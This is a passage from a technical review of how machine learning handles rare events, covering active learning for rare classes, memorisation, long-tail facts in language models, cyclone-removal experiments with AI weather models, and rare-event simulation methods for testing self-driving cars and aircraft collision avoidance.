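Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026), in *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, tested whether these rules work when one class is very rare. They artificially varied the class imbalance in two datasets to imitate the search for factory defects. Uncertainty sampling and core-set selection typically beat random selection even under heavy imbalance, but they became less efficient when the share of defects in the available data differed strongly from the share in deployment.

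Selection rules designed for imbalanced data aren't reliably better than uncertainty sampling. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules on a long-tailed set of medical images, with 10% of the images labelled. Uncertainty sampling gave a balanced test accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 49.5% for GALAXY and 52.0% for DIRECT, both of which were designed for imbalance.

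Their own method, PriorAL, adds a large pretrained model. It multiplies the probabilities from this model and a smaller one, then rescales them to add up to 1. If the result is confident, it accepts the pretrained model's label without asking anyone. Otherwise, the example may go to a person. Before deciding, it multiplies the uncertainty of each example by

w_y / w_max

where w_y is the number of unlabelled examples that the pretrained model puts in the same class, and w_max is the number in the largest class. If those numbers are 10 and 1,000, the uncertainty shrinks to 1% of its value. PriorAL therefore tends to accept labels for rare classes unchecked, which is risky if the pretrained model doesn't know those classes.

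The results fit this concern. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, PriorAL reached 40.9% with 10% of the images labelled, compared with 30.6% for the best competing method, but the pretrained model alone scored 43.1%. On an imbalanced set of news articles, the pretrained model scored only 26.6%, PriorAL 68.2% and the best competing method 76.4%. PriorAL saves over 50% of labelling according to the abstract, but based on these figures, the savings seem to depend on how well the pretrained model already performs on the task.

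### Searching from one known failure

Suppose a car misidentifies an overturned lorry, and an engineer wants to find every similar picture in the archive. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) studies this kind of search. The search starts with one picture of the wanted class and five pictures outside it. A simple classifier ranks the archive using features from a pretrained network, a user marks ten pictures as relevant or not, and the classifier is retrained. In the experiments, the datasets' true labels replaced the user's judgements.

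After 25 rounds on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, random selection had found 3.6% of the wanted class, core-set selection 3.5% and uncertainty sampling 61%. The poor result for core-set selection seems to conflict with the factory simulation, but unusual pictures are fairly likely to show a defect when they come from a production line and usually show something irrelevant when they come from a mixed collection.

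When the wanted class is rare, uncertainty sampling mostly picks pictures outside it, because most pictures near the classifier's boundary don't belong to the class. Choosing the most confident matches instead tends to find near-copies of pictures the user has already seen. Zaher and colleagues propose a compromise that takes pictures with a score of at least 0.5, starting with the least certain, and considers lower scores only if there aren't enough of these. Given pictures with scores of 0.48, 0.55 and 0.95, uncertainty sampling picks the first, the most-confident rule picks the last, and the compromise picks the one at 0.55.

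To measure variety, they divided each class into 32 clusters of similar pictures and counted the clusters in which the search had found at least one picture. With features from DINOv2, the compromise covered 95.4% of clusters on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.9% for uncertainty sampling. The advantage nearly disappeared on PlantNet300K, which has the rarest and most finely divided classes, with the median plant species making up 0.01% of the pictures. There, the compromise covered 68.4% of clusters and uncertainty sampling covered 67.8%.

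These searches were for classes, not failures of a deployed model. An overturned lorry has a recognisable appearance, but if a car fails because of a brief reflection or an unlucky combination of objects, similar-looking pictures may not cause the same failure.

### Memorising a single example

A model can benefit even from a rare case that appears only once. Feldman defined how strongly a training method memorises example i as

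mem(i) = P(correct on i | trained with i) − P(correct on i | trained without i)

A picture has a memorisation value of 0.85 if networks trained on it label it correctly 95% of the time and networks trained without it label it correctly 10% of the time. A typical picture has a value near zero, because the other pictures are enough to predict its label.

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorising unusual examples may be necessary for near-optimal accuracy. Suppose 100 training pictures each resemble nothing else in the dataset. Seventy show real but rare kinds of object, and thirty have wrong labels. A model that can't tell the two groups apart does better by memorising all 100 than by memorising none, because it gains more accuracy on future pictures like the seventy than it loses on pictures like the thirty.

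*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that memorising errors may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Measuring memorisation directly would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet. Any given picture was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and missing from that of the other 600 or so. They used 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100.

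About 32% of ImageNet pictures had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. Memorised pictures therefore contributed somewhat more to accuracy than the average picture, even though some were outliers or had wrong labels.

The effect is clearer for particular pairs of training and test pictures. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 888 test pictures whose accuracy depended noticeably on at least one memorised training picture, and 774 of these depended on exactly one. When they removed the training pictures in these pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

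### Filtering and duplicates

A filter that cleans a dataset by discarding examples with high loss, or with labels that other examples don't support, will remove some of the only examples of rare kinds along with mislabelled pictures. Average accuracy may hardly change. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points overall but by 27 points on the affected pictures. It is probably safer to use the filter to choose which labels a person checks.

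Retraining only the last layer may not repair the damage. When Feldman and Zhang kept a trained network's features and retrained just its last layer on different samples, only 38 CIFAR-100 images had memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the features. They also expect techniques that limit memorisation, such as compressing a model or training it to protect privacy, to harm under-represented groups most.

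Feldman and Zhang report that when one picture very strongly influenced another, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Part of the measured benefit of memorisation therefore comes from test pictures that nearly repeat training pictures. Removing that overlap would lower the test score without making the model worse in practice.

The experiments didn't test deduplication within the training data. Removing extra copies of common pictures should do little harm and would raise the share of rare ones. A loose definition of "duplicate" is riskier because it could remove one of the only two photographs of an unusual bee just because they look similar.

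### Rare facts in language models

In text, the rare case may be a fact that only a few documents mention. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open language model, rose from 25% for questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% for those with 10,000.

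People given the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. This shows that the documents matter, but it is weaker evidence about how many are needed, because the experiment always removed all of them.

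Larger models recall more. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models of known size, they fitted

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. By this formula, making a model ten times larger improves its score as much as having about 1,600 times as many papers on the topic. Size and frequency together explain 60% of the variation.

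Smith and colleagues use DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model they tested, to illustrate the problem. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The second topic has only 32 papers, though, so the model had to name nearly a third of everything written about it. Across all 24 topics, the model's scores had almost no correlation with frequency (0.02). The lead author co-founded the service that checked the references, but when the other authors compared it with human judgements, it never accepted a fabricated reference as real.

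A model can also store a fact without being able to produce it on request. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. For Gemini-3-Pro, the results were:

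| | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled after thinking, if stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Most of this model's failures on rarer facts were failures of recall, and "thinking", or writing out intermediate steps before answering, fixed more than half of them. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text, and even an obscure Wikipedia page is a more prominent source than most of the web. The result therefore doesn't show that large models have stored most rare facts of every kind.

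### Repeating and rephrasing rare text

Repeating rare documents during training could help, but copies of one paper contain less information than the same number of different papers. The formula by Smith and colleagues comes from differences between topics, so it may not describe cause and effect. If it did, a model with 405 billion parameters would need about 780 papers on a topic to score 0.5, or 24 times as many as exist on rural school dropout.

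*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures the effect of repetition more directly. It trains models on Wikipedia and tracks recall of each fact against the number of times the fact has appeared in training. It uses a curve rather than a single moment of learning because a model may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. Because the repetitions occur naturally in the text, frequently mentioned facts may also differ from rare ones in other ways.

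Calderon and colleagues found that changing the wording of a question made no significant difference to whether models answered it, but reversing its direction did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. If rewritten training text helps, versions that reverse the order of the two names may therefore help more than versions that only change the wording. None of these studies added copies or paraphrases of rare text to the training data to test this.

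Another option is to let the model look up facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model retrieved documents made its accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in training, although the retrieval systems still did slightly worse on rare facts.

### Events missing from the archive

Neither retrieval nor mining can find facts or events that are missing from the existing data. If an event occurs in one scene out of 10,000, a dataset of 1,150 random scenes has only an 11% chance of containing it. The mining procedure by Jiang and colleagues can also miss recorded events, because it ranks only objects that the detector has found. If the detector misses an overturned lorry in every frame, the lorry gets no rareness score and human labellers never see it.

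## Experiments that remove a rare event from the training data

When a model fails on an unusual event, researchers often can't tell whether its training data contained anything similar. In a removal experiment, they know exactly what the model was not trained on. Removing documents about trivia answers and memorised photographs showed how much models depend on particular examples. Weather researchers have used the same design to test whether a model trained on weak storms but not strong ones can forecast a strong storm.

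### Training without strong cyclones

AI weather models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, whereas traditional models solve equations for the atmosphere's motion. FourCastNet, an early AI model, takes 20 variables on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. Repeating this step extends the forecast to several days.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Tropical cyclones, also known as hurricanes or typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5. Sun and colleagues measured their strength by the lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as a storm strengthens. They made five training sets:

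- Full contained all the data.
- noTC left out every snapshot of the globe with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3–5 cyclones and 25% of the data.
- Rand was the same size as noTC but left out random snapshots without strong cyclones.
- noWP left out only snapshots with strong cyclones in the tropical Western Pacific.
- noNA did the same for the tropical North Atlantic.

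Rand controls for the amount of data. Without it, a poor result from noTC could be due to the model having a quarter less training data.

They trained five models on each set from different random starting points, and each of the 25 runs took about a week on four A100 processors. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

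One test storm was 2023's Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the Full and Rand models reached a pressure below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The noTC models forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly strengthen, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

The pattern was the same across all 20 storms. When forecasts started a day before a storm crossed the 988 hPa threshold, the noTC models had some skill for the first day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure in the typical forecast barely fell below 980 hPa. The pressure in every real storm fell below 970 hPa, so these forecasts missed the peak by about 10 hPa or more and predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. When forecasts started after a storm had crossed the threshold, the noTC models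 predicted that it would weaken, back towards the pressures in their training data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the model had become numerically unstable.

The Full and Rand models also underestimated the storms somewhat, but they performed similarly to each other, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the failure.

The Full, Rand and noTC models were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, both globally and in the tropics, and on Category 1–2 cyclones. The noTC models also predicted the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the Full models. An engineer who checked only the usual average scores would have no reason to suspect that the noTC models couldn't forecast a Category 5 storm.

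However, Sun and colleagues removed all Category 3, 4 and 5 storms from the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how FourCastNet would handle a storm only slightly stronger than any it was trained on.

### Help from another ocean

The noTC data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, probably because such storms work differently from tropical cyclones, which get their energy from condensing water vapour. Storms at middle latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts and can have very low pressure with only light winds.

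Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The noWP and noNA models, each trained without one ocean's strong cyclones, forecast that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. On three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the noWP models did about as well as the Full models. The Western Pacific is the harder test because it accounts for about 51% of the cyclones removed from noTC, compared with 9% for the North Atlantic. Both sets of models still did worse than the Full models overall, perhaps because they were trained on fewer strong cyclones.

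Sun and colleagues note that a kind of storm that is missing from the training data can't be given more weight. But a forecaster whose training data has no strong Atlantic cyclones could give more weight to strong Pacific ones. The experiment didn't test extra weight, but it suggests that the chosen examples should develop in the same way as the missing event, and that sharing an extreme value isn't enough.

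According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the maximum for the region in the training data. The review mentions a possible explanation called "translocation", in which a model applies what it has learned from similar events in other regions. One successful forecast is weaker evidence for this than the cyclone experiment, where the researchers controlled which storms the models saw.

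### Newer models and record-breaking weather

Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, partly because training it takes little compute. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way. Other researchers have tested newer models on record-breaking weather without retraining them.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed at a point on the map passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

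The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

But even a perfect forecaster could underpredict record-breaking temperatures, and by more the further they exceed the record. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. On such days when the temperature beats the record, it averages 41.1°C, so the forecast is on average 3.1°C too low. On days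 that beat the record by more than 2°C, the forecast is on average 4.7°C too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, therefore argue that growing underprediction doesn't by itself show that a model can't extrapolate.

To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. However, when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, the ranking for temperature depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. On heat and cold records in ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors measured against ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors measured against ECMWF's own analysis. HRES forecast the strength of wind records better whichever dataset they used, so the evidence of a weakness in the AI models is more convincing for wind.

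Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted misses and false alarms for records in 2022. (The Zhang here is the first author of the earlier comparison.) The table combines forecasts made between one and ten days ahead. "Missed" is the share of actual records that the model didn't forecast, and "false" is the share of forecast records that didn't happen:

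| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 48.7% | 45.7% | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 94.5% | 42.6% | 95.8% | 76.5% |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 69.7% | 37.1% | 91.3% | 68.1% |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 22.3% | 90.2% | 36.0% |

HRES misses fewer records of every kind, partly because it forecasts more of them. It predicted 1.52 times as many heat records as occurred, while Aurora predicted 0.38 times as many. A score calculated only on actual records favours HRES because it leaves out false alarms. Another score in the study favours the AI models, but it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, whereas most disaster warnings call for a heavier penalty on misses.

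Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contain roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contain the least. The models differ mostly in calibration, or how well the forecast values match what happens. If so, a weather service could catch more heat records by issuing warnings when Aurora's forecast is slightly below the record, much as a bank can lower its threshold for reporting fraud.

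*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings after a statistical correction. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that this kind of correction uses the test data, so a real forecaster might gain less from it. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) reports that AI models that make a single forecast still generally predict fewer heat extremes correctly than ECMWF's model at 10 to 15 days ahead.

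### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts, so they can give a record some probability even when the average forecast lies below it. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of them on heat records in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than all 50 forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still gave better probabilities.

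The advantage was smaller at weather stations, where 62–63% of records exceeded every ECMWF forecast and 50–52% exceeded every AI forecast. Wessel and colleagues also defined records relative to 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Its training data may therefore have included precedents for some of these records.

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021. All four AI ensembles they tested gave better probabilities than ECMWF's for heat and cold records when measured against ERA5. In two-day forecasts, their error was 18–34% lower than ECMWF's for heat beyond the record and 55–62% lower for heat at least two local standard deviations beyond it.

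Much of the AI models' advantage in the second result came from raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases went that far beyond the record, and ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. On those 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 had a 17.9% larger error than ECMWF's ensemble. The results for wind records were mixed, and the smallest AI model did worse than ECMWF throughout.

Good forecasts of local records are compatible with the cyclone result, because a temperature that is unprecedented in London may be common in Madrid, and a global model trains on data from both. The training data for the noTC models contained no strong tropical cyclones from any region. Wessel and colleagues accept that their findings don't rule out problems with extrapolation, and they suggest removal experiments to investigate them.

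### Withholding Hurricane Harvey

A removal experiment with rainfall had a more encouraging result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that generates possible continuations of a southeast Texas storm from its first hours. They withheld 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations for each.

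For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and peak. This share didn't fall systematically for more severe storms. From a single hour of Harvey's rainfall, the model generated 64 continuations lasting between 32 and 96 hours. The available record of the real storm covers 71 hours.

StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet because the researchers had it generate an extreme storm, so it didn't have to predict one from the weather. The training data may also have still included long storms with moderate rain and short storms with intense rain after the extreme combinations were removed, so StormGen could have combined long duration and intense rain from separate examples. The experiment suggests that a generator can produce useful scenarios for testing flood defences, but it is much weaker evidence that a forecasting model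 can predict an unprecedented storm.

### Simulated storms as training data

Zhang and colleagues recommend training on simulated events when no real examples exist, because physics-based climate models can produce many plausible extremes. They point out that FourCastNet forecasts cyclones much better when its training data include strong ones. But those were real storms as reconstructed in ERA5, so this result doesn't show that simulated storms would work as well.

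Several methods could supply simulated storms for training. *Gray Swan Factory* (2026) searches for small changes in starting conditions that turn an ordinary cyclone into an extreme one, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines AI with rare-event simulation. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) uses an AI model to generate a thousand 66-hour weather sequences that all end in the same extreme event, but cautions that some may be physically unrealistic. A forecasting model trained on unrealistic storms could learn the generator's errors.

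Sun and colleagues consider physics-based simulations more promising than generative AI, which hadn't yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its training data. Even a realistic simulated cyclone has to fit into the surrounding global weather, or the model may learn something false about how the two interact.

*Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes an AI model trained entirely on a detailed physics simulation. The model matched the simulation's extremes better after its developers made several changes, including to how they sampled the data and weighted the loss. The combined improvement doesn't show how much the sampling or weighting contributed. Matching a simulation's extremes also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts of real ones.

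Building physical laws into the model is another option. In a real cyclone, away from the surface, the pressure force towards the centre balances the forces due to the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Forecasts from both the Full and the noTC models violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The Full models still forecast strong cyclones far better than the noTC models, so the violation can't be the main reason the noTC models failed, and enforcing the balance might not correct that failure.

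Simulated data could be tested directly by adding simulated Category 3–5 cyclones to the noTC training set and checking whether forecast pressures for the same 20 storms then fall below 970 hPa. Sun and colleagues suggest adding synthetic storms but didn't try it.

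## Simulation studies that make rare events frequent

A realistic simulator produces failures as rarely as the real world does. If a driving system crashes on one journey in a million, estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million simulated journeys. Engineers have therefore developed algorithms that steer simulations towards failures. Some of these algorithms also estimate how often the failures would happen in normal use, while others only look for examples.

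### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the event is a collision between two cars, and the levels are smaller and smaller gaps between them. The probability of a collision is then

p = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2 | reached level 1) × …

An engineer starts by simulating 1,000 journeys. If about 100 reach the first level, the engineer discards the rest, copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again, and continues each copy with new random events.

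If there are six levels and each has a probability of 0.1, a collision has a probability of one in a million. Estimating a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 independent samples gives a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. For six independent estimates, the squared errors add up to about 0.054, so the relative error of the product is about 23%. This takes about 6,000 draws, whereas plain sampling needs about 18.5 million for the same precision.

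*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that, for a fixed number of levels, the variance is lowest when all levels are equally hard to reach. If one of the six levels had a probability of 0.001 and the other five had 0.25, the same 6,000 draws would give a relative error of about 100%.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so adaptive versions choose the levels as they run. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) studies a version that repeatedly removes the k samples furthest from failure and replaces them with samples closer to it. With 1,000 samples and k = 1, each round lowers the estimated probability by 0.1%, so reaching one in a million takes about 13,800 rounds. The paper proves that the estimate is correct on average for any k. According to *Fluctuation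 Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), the adaptive version is as precise as one with optimally placed levels when the number of samples is large.

The proof by Bréhier and colleagues assumes that each replacement is a fresh draw from all the journeys that could have got that far. In practice, copies share a history, and a hundred journeys that continue from the same early swerve contain less information than a hundred independent ones, so the 23% is a best case. Splitting also needs a good measure of how close a journey is to failure. The gap between two cars works well if they drift towards each other, but it doesn't help predict a sudden steering fault.

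### Learning where to sample

Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and corrects each sample with the weight p/q. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe the ideal q, which produces only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every sample's weight would then equal the failure probability, so one sample would be enough to find it exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability, so algorithms learn an approximation to it, called a proposal.

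The cross-entropy method learns a proposal in rounds:

1. Draw samples from the current proposal.
2. Rank them by how close they came to failure, and set a temporary threshold that the top 10%, for example, exceed.
3. Fit a new proposal to those samples, giving each the weight p/q.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one.

Suppose a disturbance follows N(0,1) and the system fails if it exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. With a bell curve of adjustable mean as the proposal and plenty of samples, the first threshold is 1.28 and the mean moves from 0 to 1.75. The next two rounds move the mean to 3.32 and then 4.80, where about half of all draws are failures. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 540 draws from this final proposal, compared with 100 million from the original distribution.

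A simulated journey contains many disturbances in sequence, so Corso and colleagues train a neural network that outputs a distribution for each disturbance based on the current state.

### Missing half the failures

If the system also failed when the disturbance was below −4.75, the proposal centred on 4.80 would practically never produce such a failure, so the estimate would be half the true value. The calculated error would still be small, because it is based on samples that would include practically none of these failures.

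Corso and colleagues observed this with a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright against random pushes. The pendulum can fall left or right, and it falls in about one run in 51,000. With a single proposal and 50,000 samples, their method's estimates were 51% too low on average. The estimates varied by only about two percentage points over ten repetitions, so repeating the experiment did not reveal the error.

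With two proposals, one came to specialise in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right, and the estimates were only 4% too low on average. But adding a second proposal didn't always help. When the pushes could take only a few fixed values, estimates from a simpler cross-entropy method were 51% too low with one proposal and 62% too low with two.

Plain sampling would have been a weak check, since 50,000 ordinary runs average only about one fall. Someone who understands pendulums knows to look for falls in two directions, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a self-driving car can fail. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes earlier work that calculates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of a single estimate. An upper bound is probably a better basis for a safety decision if the proposal might have missed some kinds of failure.

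Corso and colleagues also report that their methods failed in early experiments with many simultaneous disturbances, which is the usual situation in traffic.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. If x_t is the disturbance at time t and s_t is the state of the simulation, the aim is to maximise

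Π p(x_t | s_t), provided the run ends in a failure

A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to maximize reward, chooses the disturbances. Its reward at each step is log p(x_t | s_t), so more likely disturbances earn more. At the end of the run, it gets a bonus if there was a failure, or a penalty that grows with how far the run was from one. The penalty guides the search before it has found any failures.

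*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the researchers couldn't see their internal state. The search instead chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determined the pilots' manoeuvres. The same seeds recreate the same flight, so the search could return to a promising moment and try different continuations.

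A failure meant two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain sampling found no failures in the same computing time as the search. The 18% and 25% aren't failure rates, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the search chose the pilots' moves.

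In one failure, three aircraft exchanged conflicting messages, and the system told them all to climb at the same rate, which did not separate them. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures were less realistic. Some required a pilot to swerve suddenly towards another aircraft, which is even rarer in reality than in the simulation because real pilots receive early traffic alerts that the simulator left out.

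Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, didn't. They found 28, from ten starting positions. In the reverse search, for encounters in which only TCAS failed, they found 39, from 22 starting positions. ACAS X was also safer in large random simulations, where its risk of near-collision was 17% to 54% lower than that of TCAS.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than the tree search used for aircraft and was more efficient.

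Fixing the most likely failure may barely reduce the overall risk. If 1,000 other failures are each half as likely, it accounts for only 0.2% of the total probability of failure. A search that finds no failure also doesn't prove that none exists. Lee and colleagues found none in 82 of the encounters they searched between two aircraft, and couldn't tell whether no failure was possible or the search had missed one.

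### Dense reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning struggles when very few events affect the outcome, a problem known as the curse of rarity. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained background vehicles to test a self-driving car. To overcome the problem, they removed the moments that weren't safety-critical from the training data and joined up the rest.

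They call a state critical if the background vehicles' actions there can change the probability of a crash. A network's action probabilities π(a | s) depend on its parameters, and each step contributes q · ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s) to the gradient, where q is the expected future reward after action a. In an uncritical state, q is the same for every action, so the average contribution is

Σ π(a | s) · q · ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s) = q · ∇Σ π(a | s) = q · ∇1 = 0

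Removing these states therefore reduces noise without changing the average gradient, as in Liu and Feng's theorem on the curse of rarity. In practice, Feng and colleagues identify critical states by estimating the chance of a crash within the next second.

In the first test of the idea, a network earned a reward for making the eight vehicles nearest the car cause a crash. Editing removed 99.3% of the steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the critical states learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and caused a collision. Editing removed the 28 steps between the two manoeuvres, so the network could connect them more easily.

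Estimating a crash rate also requires weights. In this version, background vehicles mostly behave like drivers in recorded traffic, but in critical states the network sets the probability that one selected vehicle makes a dangerous move. The probabilities don't change in other states, so those steps don't affect a journey's weight. This reduces the extreme weights that importance sampling tends to produce on long journeys.

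Each crash gives the network a negative reward in proportion to the crash's weights, and a journey without a crash gives zero. This favours proposals that give precise estimates, provided the training data include every important kind of crash. But a network that collects its own data can also improve its reward by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. When Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own data, it caused more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting data with a fixed rule that makes the dangerous move 1% of the time.

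### Acceleration in simulation and on test tracks

The table shows how many tests Feng and colleagues needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
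| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among virtual vehicles. A traffic simulator controlled these vehicles, made them respond to the real car's movements, and sent their positions to the car by radio. The tests therefore covered the car's decisions and physical response, but not its sensors' ability to detect other vehicles.

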